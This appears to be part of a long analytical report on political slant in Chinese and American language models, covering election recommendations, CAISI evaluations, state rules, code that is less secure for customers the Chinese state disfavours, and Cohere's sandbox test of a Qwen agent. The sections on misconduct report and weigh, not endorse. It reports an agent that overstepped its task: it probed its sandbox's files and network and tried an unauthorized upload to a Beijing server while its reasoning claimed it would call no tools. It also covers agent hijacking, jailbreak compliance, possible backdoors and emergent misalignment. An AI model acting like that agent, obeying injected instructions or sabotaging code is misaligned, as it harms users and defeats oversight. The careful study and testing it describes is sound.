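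The cause of Grok's lean is less clear. In a follow-up, the team switched off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections, while GPT did so in only 43. Because the team made both changes at once, we can't tell which one mattered. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Grok refused 27 times out of 30 without web access. It adds that Grok drew on conservative sources, and that the researchers found extra instructions, hidden from users, in some of its requests. Grok's lean may therefore come largely from its searches and instructions, and less from its weights.

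The experiment also forced the models to make a choice that ordinary users may never get from them. 林 reports that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. The results apply when a developer connects to the models directly and demands a name, which could still matter if the developer is building a voting guide.

An even split between parties is the natural baseline when a question reveals nothing about the voter, but if the voter's views are known, it is better to check whether the recommendation fits them. In *LLMs as voting advice machines*, models advised invented voters with stated party sympathies. GPT-5.2 recommended each party in 16.7% of its answers and refused in the rest. No model recommended a Republican to a voter who leaned Democratic, or the reverse. GPT-5.2 is older than the model Convovo tested, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a model could pass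 this test and still fail Convovo's, which requires it to choose a party for a voter it knows nothing about.

### State narratives in Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the findings on security and political content separately.

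CAISI's security tests included agent hijacking, in which an attacker slips instructions into material an agent is working on. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. Some of the R1-0528 agents sent login details to the simulated attacker. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

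For the political test, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*, CAISI asked 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and counted the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives in the answers that it considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one DeepSeek model, V3.1, repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was therefore about double theirs in English and at least four times theirs in Chinese.

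The hijacking score needs no political baseline, but the narrative score depends on which claims CAISI put on its list and why it judged them misleading. Neither score shows that DeepSeek acted maliciously. A model that strangers can easily hijack is insecure, but its developer would usually like to fix that defect.

CAISI is also part of a government that wants American models to win. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a good reason to compare CAISI's measurements with those from other sources, though it doesn't make them wrong.

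CAISI ran a larger version of the narrative test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. It agreed with very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with the September ones, because it had since added questions and narratives.

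Several of CAISI's 2026 evaluations have no narrative score. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers capability and cost, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers only hacking. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes security, and the model did fairly well on it. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked, but GLM-5.2 was less resistant than closed American models to attacks that CAISI developed itself. Z.ai is subject to the same Chinese content rules as DeepSeek, so a model developed under those rules doesn't necessarily have poor security.

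### How the choice of test changes the lean

In October 2026, the model-testing company Vals AI published a broader study, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026). Ozerov put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, supports government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". The scale runs from −1 to +1, and mixed answers score zero.

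Readers can choose whether a refusal counts as zero, as fully pro-China or not at all. Suppose a model refuses 40 questions out of 100 and gives mixed answers to the other 60. The same answers score 0 if refusals count as zero and 0.4 if they count as fully pro-China.

The most pro-China models in the study were mostly Chinese, but their answers varied a lot. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes". DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely did and tended to endorse official positions instead. This may be a change from early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 refused or deflected roughly 85% of sensitive prompts, according to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026). A test that counts only refusals would now miss much of the slant.

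Most models, including American ones, gave more favourable answers about China when Ozerov asked in Simplified Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Multi-part case study on China’s media*, reports the same pattern for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. This can happen without anyone instructing an American model to favour China, because models learn from Chinese text that state censorship has shaped. But Ozerov found much larger differences between languages in Chinese models, so the available text probably isn't the whole explanation.

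Models also generally gave answers less favourable to China when told that a US company was using them. When they had to answer yes or no, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected. One OpenAI image generator sometimes inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer, used balance as its baseline when it tested models on 967 sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time. Aleph Alpha competes with these companies. Balance is also a poor standard for some factual questions. If someone asks whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, the accurate answer is yes, and giving equal weight to a denial would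 make the answer less accurate.

### Two governments that regulate slant

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require services for the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". The official list of these values includes democracy, freedom and patriotism, but The Washington Times (2025) calls the phrase a euphemism for supporting the ruling party's narratives. The measures also forbid content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or damages the country's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment.

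In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee turned these rules into tests in a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is violations of core socialist values, and others include discrimination and commercial misconduct. A developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

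The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a model that avoids politics altogether would fail. This may help explain why many recent Chinese models repeat official positions instead of declining to answer, though Ozerov's study doesn't test this.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order's own baseline is hardly neutral, since its main example of an ideology to keep out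 is "diversity, equity and inclusion".

The White House budget office issued the procurement guidance in December 2025. Agencies must write both principles into their contracts and obtain documents from suppliers, such as the acceptable use rules and a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. They must also give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. Under the order, if a supplier breaks such a contract and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

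Intent matters under the American order but not in the Chinese tests, which are based only on a model's answers. GPT's preference for Democrats in Convovo's study would not by itself violate the order, because OpenAI may not have intended it and the question required a choice. Grok's preference for Republicans wouldn't either, although hidden instructions to favour them would be much harder to defend.

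The two governments also differ on when content becomes a security matter. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the 2024 document covers political content alongside the security of training data and models. The American order treats slant in government software mainly as a question of accuracy and trust, and it allows exceptions for national security systems.

American officials take a different approach to slant in Chinese models. NIST's summary of the DeepSeek evaluation lists censorship alongside security shortcomings as a possible risk to national security. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise combines the "behavior and security properties" of Chinese models in a single finding. Some governments have also banned DeepSeek from official devices, but they had other concerns too, including where users' data went.

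This double standard has some justification, because a hostile government could order its companies to change their models' answers during a crisis, with little warning to users abroad. But that risk concerns who controls future changes to a model. It doesn't make an existing answer about Taiwan a security breach, and it hardly applies to an open-weight copy that nobody in China can update.

### If every model has values

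One argument against calling slanted models malicious is that every useful model is slanted relative to some reasonable baseline. Developers choose which answers to reward, and any choice favours some view on contested subjects, even if the choice is to refuse or to describe both sides equally. If slant counted as malice, every useful model would be malicious, and the word could not be used to tell them apart.

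This is a good argument that slant alone doesn't make a model malicious. It doesn't show that a slanted model can never be malicious, because even if every model has some slant, someone can still use slant to harm people deliberately.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, compares the slants of DeepSeek's models, which increasingly follow Chinese content law, and Grok, which insisted that Elon Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Uren concludes that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results, which may include effects on the security of the code it writes.

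The usual reply is that deliberately lying on behalf of a state is different from holding contested values. Two people can disagree about whether the Chinese government deserves praise and still agree that soldiers killed protesters in 1989. If a developer knows this and trains its model to deny it, the developer is deceiving users, whatever the baseline for political balance. The House Select Committee on the CCP accuses DeepSeek of this sort of deception, saying that it "covertly manipulates" its results to match propaganda, as Chinese law requires. The law is public, so the manipulation isn't entirely covert, but users don't learn which answers it has affected.

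The reply is right about lies, but much of the measured slant involves no lies. When the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service asked DeepSeek about a Chinese ambassador's claim that former Soviet republics have no effective status in international law, DeepSeek often said it was unable to answer, which withholds a fact without denying it. CAISI's category of "inaccurate and misleading" narratives mixes false claims with selective ones, and Ozerov's measure can count a true statement as pro-China if it agrees with an official position. None of these scores measures how often a model deliberately states falsehoods.

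It is also hard to say who deliberately caused a particular answer. The state writes the rules, the developer applies them, and some of the slant comes from text that neither wrote for that purpose. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that widespread use of Chinese models embeds the party's ideology abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". A French bakery that runs such a model on its website may repeat a false claim without anyone there intending it.

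The deception seems to matter more than the state's involvement. If xAI had instructed Grok to say that Musk was fitter than James, knowing this was false, that would also be a deliberate falsehood, told for an owner rather than a government. A state has more power, can do more damage with a lie, and may be able to punish a company that refuses to tell it. These are reasons to worry more about state propaganda, but not to classify a false sentence as malicious code.

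### R1 1776 as a test

In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. Its experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company trained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages. It then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples and reported that it answered the sensitive questions and kept its ability in mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity was offering R1 to its own customers, so it had a commercial reason to present the retraining as a success.

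Other evidence suggests such repairs are often incomplete. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that a smaller version of R1 1776 resisted censorship, but a compressed copy of it again refused in line with the party's positions. Ozerov found that some retrained Qwen models leaned less towards China, though the original lean could reappear. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's guidance.

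R1 1776 is a useful test case because Perplexity changed the political answers of another company's model, which is technically what a propagandist would do. A definition of malice that covered any such change would include R1 1776, while one that covered only changes for the worse would need a political baseline to judge them against. Chinese regulators would presumably consider the original model compliant and Perplexity's version harmful. Perplexity also chose its test topics from subjects that the Chinese government censors, so its test couldn't show whether the model was equally frank about subjects that are sensitive in the United States.

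Some of the changes are easier to defend than others. If R1 refuses to discuss the killings of 1989 and R1 1776 describes them accurately, the new answer is better, whichever government the reader prefers. The historical record can't settle whether Taiwan ought to be independent, so on that question R1 1776 may have replaced one contestable answer with another.

DeepSeek's licence also allowed Perplexity to make these changes. Perplexity announced them and gave the modified model a new name, so people who downloaded R1 1776 could know what they were getting. If someone had uploaded the same weights under the name DeepSeek-R1, the answers about 1989 would have been just as accurate, but the uploader would have deceived anyone who wanted DeepSeek's own model, including a researcher trying to measure its censorship.

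## Slants that make a model's code less secure

Political slant usually affects what a model writes about politics, but three companies have reported that some Chinese models also write less secure programs when the prompt mentions a customer whom the Chinese government dislikes or treats as a rival. If the effect is real, this kind of slant should be easier to judge than a flattering answer, because people who disagree about Taiwan can still agree that a website leaks its users' data.

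### DeepSeek-R1 and a customer in Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, the model that Perplexity retrained. Researchers at CrowdStrike, which sells security products, wrote 50 coding tasks and gave the model a short system prompt describing it as a coding assistant. They then added phrases irrelevant to the tasks, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every task five times in each of 121 configurations, including one with nothing added, so each model received 30,250 prompts.

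A second language model scored the security of each response. To check this judge, a person scored 85 responses by the same method. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then refused to write it. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, not through DeepSeek's app, so a filter in the app can't explain the refusals.

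In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web application and included several politically sensitive terms in the prompt. Every version had severe flaws. One had a working sign-up form but left its administration page open to anyone. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the code also had flaws, but CrowdStrike considered them much less serious.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the results, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Two months earlier, CrowdStrike senior vice president Adam Meyers and other experts had been more open to that possibility. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* lists their possible explanations, including sabotage under government orders and training on poorer code from projects in Tibet or Xinjiang.

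According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, code for the militant group Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. This is hard to explain as part of a plan to harm Beijing's critics, because almost every government opposes Islamic State. DeepSeek may instead write worse code for groups it associates with wrongdoing.

### How much of the gap could be chance

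The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 43%. CrowdStrike describes it as "almost 50%", which a hurried reader could take to mean that half the programs were vulnerable.

The study's appendix makes a rough statistical check possible. Each configuration produced 250 responses (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs and 19% is 47 or 48. The average of the two rates is 23.1%, and the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

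√(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

The gap is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. If the added words made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. This narrowly passes the usual 5% threshold, and the data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from 1 to 16 points. The calculation treats all 250 responses as independent, which is a simplification because both groups used the same tasks.

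The researchers could also make 120 such comparisons with the baseline. If none of the added phrases had any effect, about six comparisons would still pass the 5% threshold on average, and one or two would show an increase of at least 8.2 points. With the simplest correction, which divides the threshold by 120, a configuration would need a rate of about 33% to pass, and the Tibetan control system's rate is well below that. CrowdStrike says that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but it names no test and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons.

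The Tibetan example also changes two things at once, because the baseline mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. R1 may write less secure code for control systems regardless of location. CrowdStrike also tested control systems without naming a location, which could answer this, but the article doesn't give the rate of insecure code for those prompts.

A better use of the same data is to compare the 3,000 responses from the twelve configurations that mention Tibet with the 3,000 that mention no place or group. With samples this large, a gap of little more than two percentage points would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. CrowdStrike may have done something like this, since it says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. Those three names would be unlikely to stand out by chance. The effect is probably real,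 but 27.2% is a poor guide to its size, especially if CrowdStrike chose the example because the rise was large.

The judging model's errors make the size of the gap somewhat uncertain. If the model was wrong equally often for every customer, the true gap would be larger than the measured one. But if words such as "Uyghur" in a program affected its scores, part of the measured gap could come from the judging model itself. The 85 human scores are too few to check this separately for each group.

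### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models for organisations that run them, avoided some of these problems in its study of Alibaba's coding model, Qwen3-Coder (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). Hirundo repeatedly asked the model to write the same web service, with user accounts and storage for private text, and changed only the customer named in the system prompt. It then ran each program and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, so the results didn't depend on another model's judgement.

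Luria's headline findings are all relative increases. Antipov (2026) gives the underlying rates in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*. In the table, "hackable" means at least one attack worked, and "leaking" means any logged-in user could read everyone else's private text.

| Study | Comparison | Rates | Gap | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Vulnerable code: control system in Tibet v. no customer named | 27.2% v. 19% | 8.2 points | 43% |
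| Luria | Hackable apps: US v. Chinese defence contractor | 70% v. 59% | 11 points | 19% |
| Luria | Leaking apps: Hong Kong democracy group v. neutral customer | 47% v. 37% | 10 points | 28% |
| Luria | Hackable apps when the prompt also asked for secure code: US contractor v. neutral customer | 74% v. 59% | 15 points | 27% |

The comparison between the two defence contractors is the cleanest, because the prompts differ only in the country. Hirundo made 190 apps for each contractor. By the same method as before, chance would produce a gap as large as this one, or as either of the other two, about 2% or 3% of the time. All three gaps would narrowly fail the test if the 5% threshold were divided by three to account for the three comparisons.

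*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that Hirundo picked this task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small sample of 11. The gap on a typical task is therefore probably smaller. Hirundo says the study can't show whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

Hirundo then changed the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and it reports that all three gaps disappeared. In the retrained model, 56% of the US contractor's apps and 55% of the Chinese contractor's were hackable. The Hong Kong group's apps leaked 26% of the time, compared with 30% for neutral customers. Hirundo says the retraining used no programming tasks or customer descriptions.

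These figures are encouraging, but they prove less than Luria claims. A gap can be statistically significant before a change and not after it even if the change did nothing. The gap between the two contractors shrank by about 10 points, and with samples this size, a change that large would happen by chance about one time in six. The change for the Hong Kong group is harder to dismiss, since it would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But the neutral customers' apps also leaked less often after the retraining, 30% of the time instead of 37%, so Hirundo may have altered more than the model's politics. In another comparison, the retrained model still wrote significantly weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer.

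Luria also says that Hirundo was the first to prove that the problem is in the weights. Hirundo ran the model itself, so the behaviour almost certainly comes from the weights, but CrowdStrike had already run R1's raw weights a year earlier. Hirundo's new contribution would be evidence that the party's political alignment causes the gap. That evidence comes entirely from a before-and-after comparison by Hirundo, which offers the remedy.

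It isn't clear that anyone else has confirmed the result. Antipov wrote on 29 October that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions. As of 1 November, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team. Hirundo has published the retrained model, so other researchers can test it.

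### The report behind the OECD entry

*Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, makes a broader claim about four Chinese models. The summary is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. It classifies the matter as an incident in which harm has already occurred, although the flawed programs came from a test by researchers.

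*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the large US government contractor Booz Allen, compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It measured how their vulnerability scores changed when the prompt said the code was for a US federal agency. The score rose by 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, didn't change for Kimi K2.5, and fell by 18% for Claude.

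All five figures are relative changes in a score, so the 130% doesn't mean that Qwen3-Coder's programs were vulnerable 130% more often. The technical appendix gives no margins of error. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. An even split across five models and 27 versions of the prompt would give seven or eight programs per combination. The company repeated key tests up to 15 times, but a change of 5% could easily be noise in samples of that size.

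The appendix is also inconsistent about refusals. It says the Chinese models refused China-related versions of certain government tasks "in all cases", but the highest refusal rate in its chart is 80%.

Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and that it saw no models inserting backdoors. Yet the report calls the vulnerabilities "highly obfuscated", and the headline of the Booz Allen press release says the models produce and obfuscate vulnerable code. Those words suggest that something disguised the flaws, but the evidence is that standard scanners missed them, which also happens with ordinary mistakes. Antipov reports that when Hirundo ran one such scanner on 1,840 apps, the scanner flagged two, while BaxBench's attacks worked on 1,144. The typical flaw was a missing check on who owned the data, and the scanner's rules weren't good at detecting missing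 checks.

Outside experts disagreed about the report when Fox News asked them. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, said Booz Allen had published too little evidence to support its causal claims or to generalise about Chinese models. He also thought few real officials would announce their employer in a prompt. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers. He expected the difference in security to be fairly small in practice.

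Heim also answered the point about unrealistic prompts. A coding agent reads existing files, and a licence notice at the top of one may name the agency that owns it, so the model can learn who the customer is even if no user mentions it.

In its report, Booz Allen promotes its own testing platform and urges the US government to ban untrusted models, including the Chinese ones it tested, from government and critical infrastructure work. Hirundo's result for Qwen3-Coder agrees in direction with Booz Allen's and comes from a better test. But the sizes differ widely, with a 19% relative rise in hackable apps in one study and a 130% rise in a score in the other. Neither study replicates the other, because they used different tasks, measures and comparisons.

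### Irrelevant words in other models' prompts

Any extra words in a prompt may change the code, whether or not they are political. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that how a request is phrased can affect how secure open models' code is. Adding "based in Tibet" changes a prompt's grammar as well as its subject, so a fair test also needs phrases of the same form about places that are not politically sensitive for the Chinese government.

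Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) show in *Identity or Prompt Noise?* how easily chance can look like bias in such tests. They gave seven models fixed programming tasks while assigning each model an identity, such as a nationality or an occupation, and ran 30.7 million of the resulting programs. Country seemed at first to matter most, because average results differed more between countries than between occupations or genders in 12 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

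The researchers then shuffled the identity labels within each task 1,000 times to measure how much the averages would differ by chance. For countries, the median ratio of the real spread to the shuffled spread was 1.00, which is what chance would produce. The country averages had differed so much mainly because each was based on fewer programs. Occupation had a small effect on how the models wrote code, but no consistent effect on whether the code worked.

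This doesn't refute the findings about DeepSeek and Qwen, since Eren and colleagues tested no Chinese models and didn't measure security. But CrowdStrike could apply the same shuffling method to its own 30,250 responses, which would be more informative than a single example from Tibet.

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) measured security in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, using 18 descriptions of the user and two American models. They found no systematic pattern in the vulnerabilities. The descriptions did affect whether programs worked. Compared with a neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse and GPT-OSS-120B did better. The security result is weak evidence because it came from automated scans of the code, the kind of check that missed nearly every flaw in Hirundo's apps.

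### Emergent misalignment as an explanation

If the gaps are real and nobody planted them, something else must connect politics with the security of the model's code. CrowdStrike suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also makes it behave badly elsewhere.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave no such answers. When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The model therefore seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as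 well as how to write insecure code.

A later study, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), offers a closer comparison with DeepSeek. It describes versions of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on a mix of insecure code and other data. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests, but a system prompt about coding acted as an accidental trigger, making them give misaligned answers more often. This rate rose with the share of insecure code in their training.

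CrowdStrike's explanation reverses the direction of these experiments, in which models trained on insecure code went on to give bad answers. DeepSeek's training to follow the party's line would have taught it to associate "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with something bad, so that it behaves badly when those words appear, in this case by writing insecure code. This is plausible, and it would also explain the result for Islamic State. But neither experiment trained a model on political rules and then measured the security of its code. The closest test is Hirundo's retraining, which removed political behaviour, and the gaps shrank.

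Booz Allen's result for Kimi K2.5 doesn't fit this explanation well. Kimi refused politically sensitive requests, sometimes citing Chinese law, but its code was no less secure when written for a US agency, so political training evidently doesn't have to damage a model's code. Poor training data might explain the results for Tibet, but there is no obvious reason why a model would have seen worse code from American defence contractors than from Chinese ones.

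### Unsafe, defective or malicious

If judged by harm, a model that writes exploitable code is unsafe whatever its developer wanted. Luria takes roughly this view, writing that the customer gets the same weakened app "whatever the cause". If the test is intent, these models are defective but not malicious unless someone can show that their developers wanted the flaws. Luria still describes the earlier findings from CrowdStrike and Booz Allen as "early evidence of backdoors", which goes further than either company did. A side effect of political training doesn't meet NIST's definition of a trojan, which requires a malicious modification.

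The trigger raised the rate of bad behaviour by about 93 points in the agents that researchers had trained to leak data, compared with 8 to 15 points in these studies. An effect this small would achieve little as deliberate sabotage, which is some evidence against it, but a cautious saboteur might prefer an effect that is hard to notice.

For a buyer who cares only about harm, their own risk matters more than the gap between customers. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, notes that even the Chinese contractor's apps failed 59% of the time, so anyone using Qwen's code would need other safeguards. Code from American models needs them too. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports a test of four leading American models in which only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task was designed to expose. Checkmarx,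 which sells application security, paid for that study.

Suppose a charity for Tibetan refugees is choosing between two models. The first writes vulnerable code 19% of the time for customers in general but 27% of the time for the charity. The second writes vulnerable code 30% of the time for everyone. If both models' flaws are accidental and equally serious, the charity should choose the first. Its code for the charity is less secure than its code for other customers, but still safer than the second model's.

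The choice may change if somebody planted the extra flaws in the first model. That person may know which flaws to look for in the charity's software and have a reason to attack it, so a planted flaw is more dangerous than an accidental one of the same kind. The charity also wouldn't know what else that person had planted, and couldn't find out by retesting the model with the word "Tibet".

If the model is merely defective, the charity can treat it much like an unreliable programmer. The charity can leave its own name out of prompts and files, attack its website before launch, and have a person check who is allowed to read each record. Asking the model for secure code is probably not enough, since when Hirundo did that, 74% of the US contractor's apps were still hackable. CrowdStrike recommends testing a model in the setting where the buyer will use it, which for the charity means including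 the files and instructions that identify it.

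## Evidence that a harmful behaviour was intended

Testing can show that a model did something harmful and, with enough tests, how often it does so. It can't show that a person intended the harm, because a model can pick up harmful behaviour in training that nobody wanted. These three questions need to be kept separate in a case from October 2026, where there is good evidence that the model did something harmful, thin evidence of how often, and almost no evidence that anyone intended it.

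### The upload attempt in Cohere's sandbox

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, describes a security test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model for which Ko counted refusals about 1989. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, ran the model as an agent in a sandbox with no internet connection. According to Franzen's *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (2026), the task came from a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work. The model had to write a rule that detects when someone uses curl, a common file-transfer tool, to download a script and then runs the script.

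Instead of writing the rule, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and read its network settings. It then issued a command to upload a test string to a storage bucket at an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. The sandbox blocked the request. Just before this, the model had generated reasoning text stating that it would not call any tools. Cornelißen (2026), citing The Register in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, adds that the same text referred to an earlier conversation that never took place.

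The upload would not have given away any secrets, because the command contained only the test string, not the list of files or the network settings. But nobody had authorised a connection to Beijing. Cohere warns that on a developer's laptop the request would have reached the server before anyone noticed.

Cohere has a commercial interest in the story. It sells its models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider and competes with Qwen, as AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) points out. Cornelißen notes that Cohere used the same post to call for government requirements on where models come from. But Cohere also volunteered facts that make the incident less alarming, including that it was rare and might have an innocent cause.

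After developers criticised the post, Cohere released a record of the model's output, the raw token IDs (the numbers that stand for pieces of text) and a script for repeating part of the test. Because the weights are public, anyone can feed the tokens back into the model and check whether it could plausibly have produced them. The release covers only one incident, though, and the record stops before the result of the upload command. There is little reason to doubt that the model issued the command, but outsiders have only Cohere's account of what happened next.

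Alibaba had not replied to VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October. One day's silence says little about what the company knew.

### How many calls it takes to see a rare behaviour

Cohere says the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 in its tests. A service that handles 10 million agent turns a week could therefore see up to 100 such calls. That estimate assumes ordinary work triggers the behaviour as often as Cohere's tests did. An agent that answers a bakery's email never receives a task about malicious downloads, so its rate may be much lower.

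If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each call, the chance of seeing it at least once in n calls is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p of the behaviour on each call is one in 100,000, a tester who makes 10,000 calls has only a 10% chance of seeing it, and one who makes 100,000 has a 63% chance. For a 95% chance, the tester needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) calls, which is about 300,000. If p is one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million.

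When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. This is consistent with Cohere's account, because a behaviour this rare would almost never appear in a second run. It is also evidence against the prompt containing a reliable trigger. The data-leaking agents described earlier responded to more than 94% of queries containing their trigger, so a model like that would behave correctly on a second run less than 6% of the time.

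If Cohere saw exactly one such upload in 100,000 calls, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 4 million to one in 18,000.

It is also unclear whether Qwen is unusual. Franzen notes that Cohere published no comparable results for Llama, DeepSeek, Kimi or its own models. The comparison would be expensive. If Qwen attempts an unrequested upload once in 100,000 calls and a rival never does, a researcher would have to make about 600,000 calls to each model to expect six uploads from Qwen and none from the rival. That result would be fairly convincing, since two models with the same rate would split six uploads that unevenly only about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). Without such a comparison, the incident is weak evidence about Chinese models in particular.

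### Replays that start in the middle

Cohere also tried to find out what had triggered the upload. Its researchers gave the model the start of its own command and sampled hundreds of completions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that 23% to 36% of the completions included the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to take credentials, though its sandbox contained none.

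The researchers then added an option that tells curl to save a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Most of this 46-fold rise in watchlist hosts follows from the model being 23 times as likely to write any web address at all. If every watchlist host counted as a web address, these hosts' share of the addresses doubled, from an eighth to a quarter. Even that doubling is uncertain, because 0.5% of a few hundred completions is only one or two cases.

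Critics objected that a model given half of a network command will naturally finish it with a network address. This objection is valid for these follow-up tests but doesn't apply to the original upload attempt, which Cohere says happened without such help.

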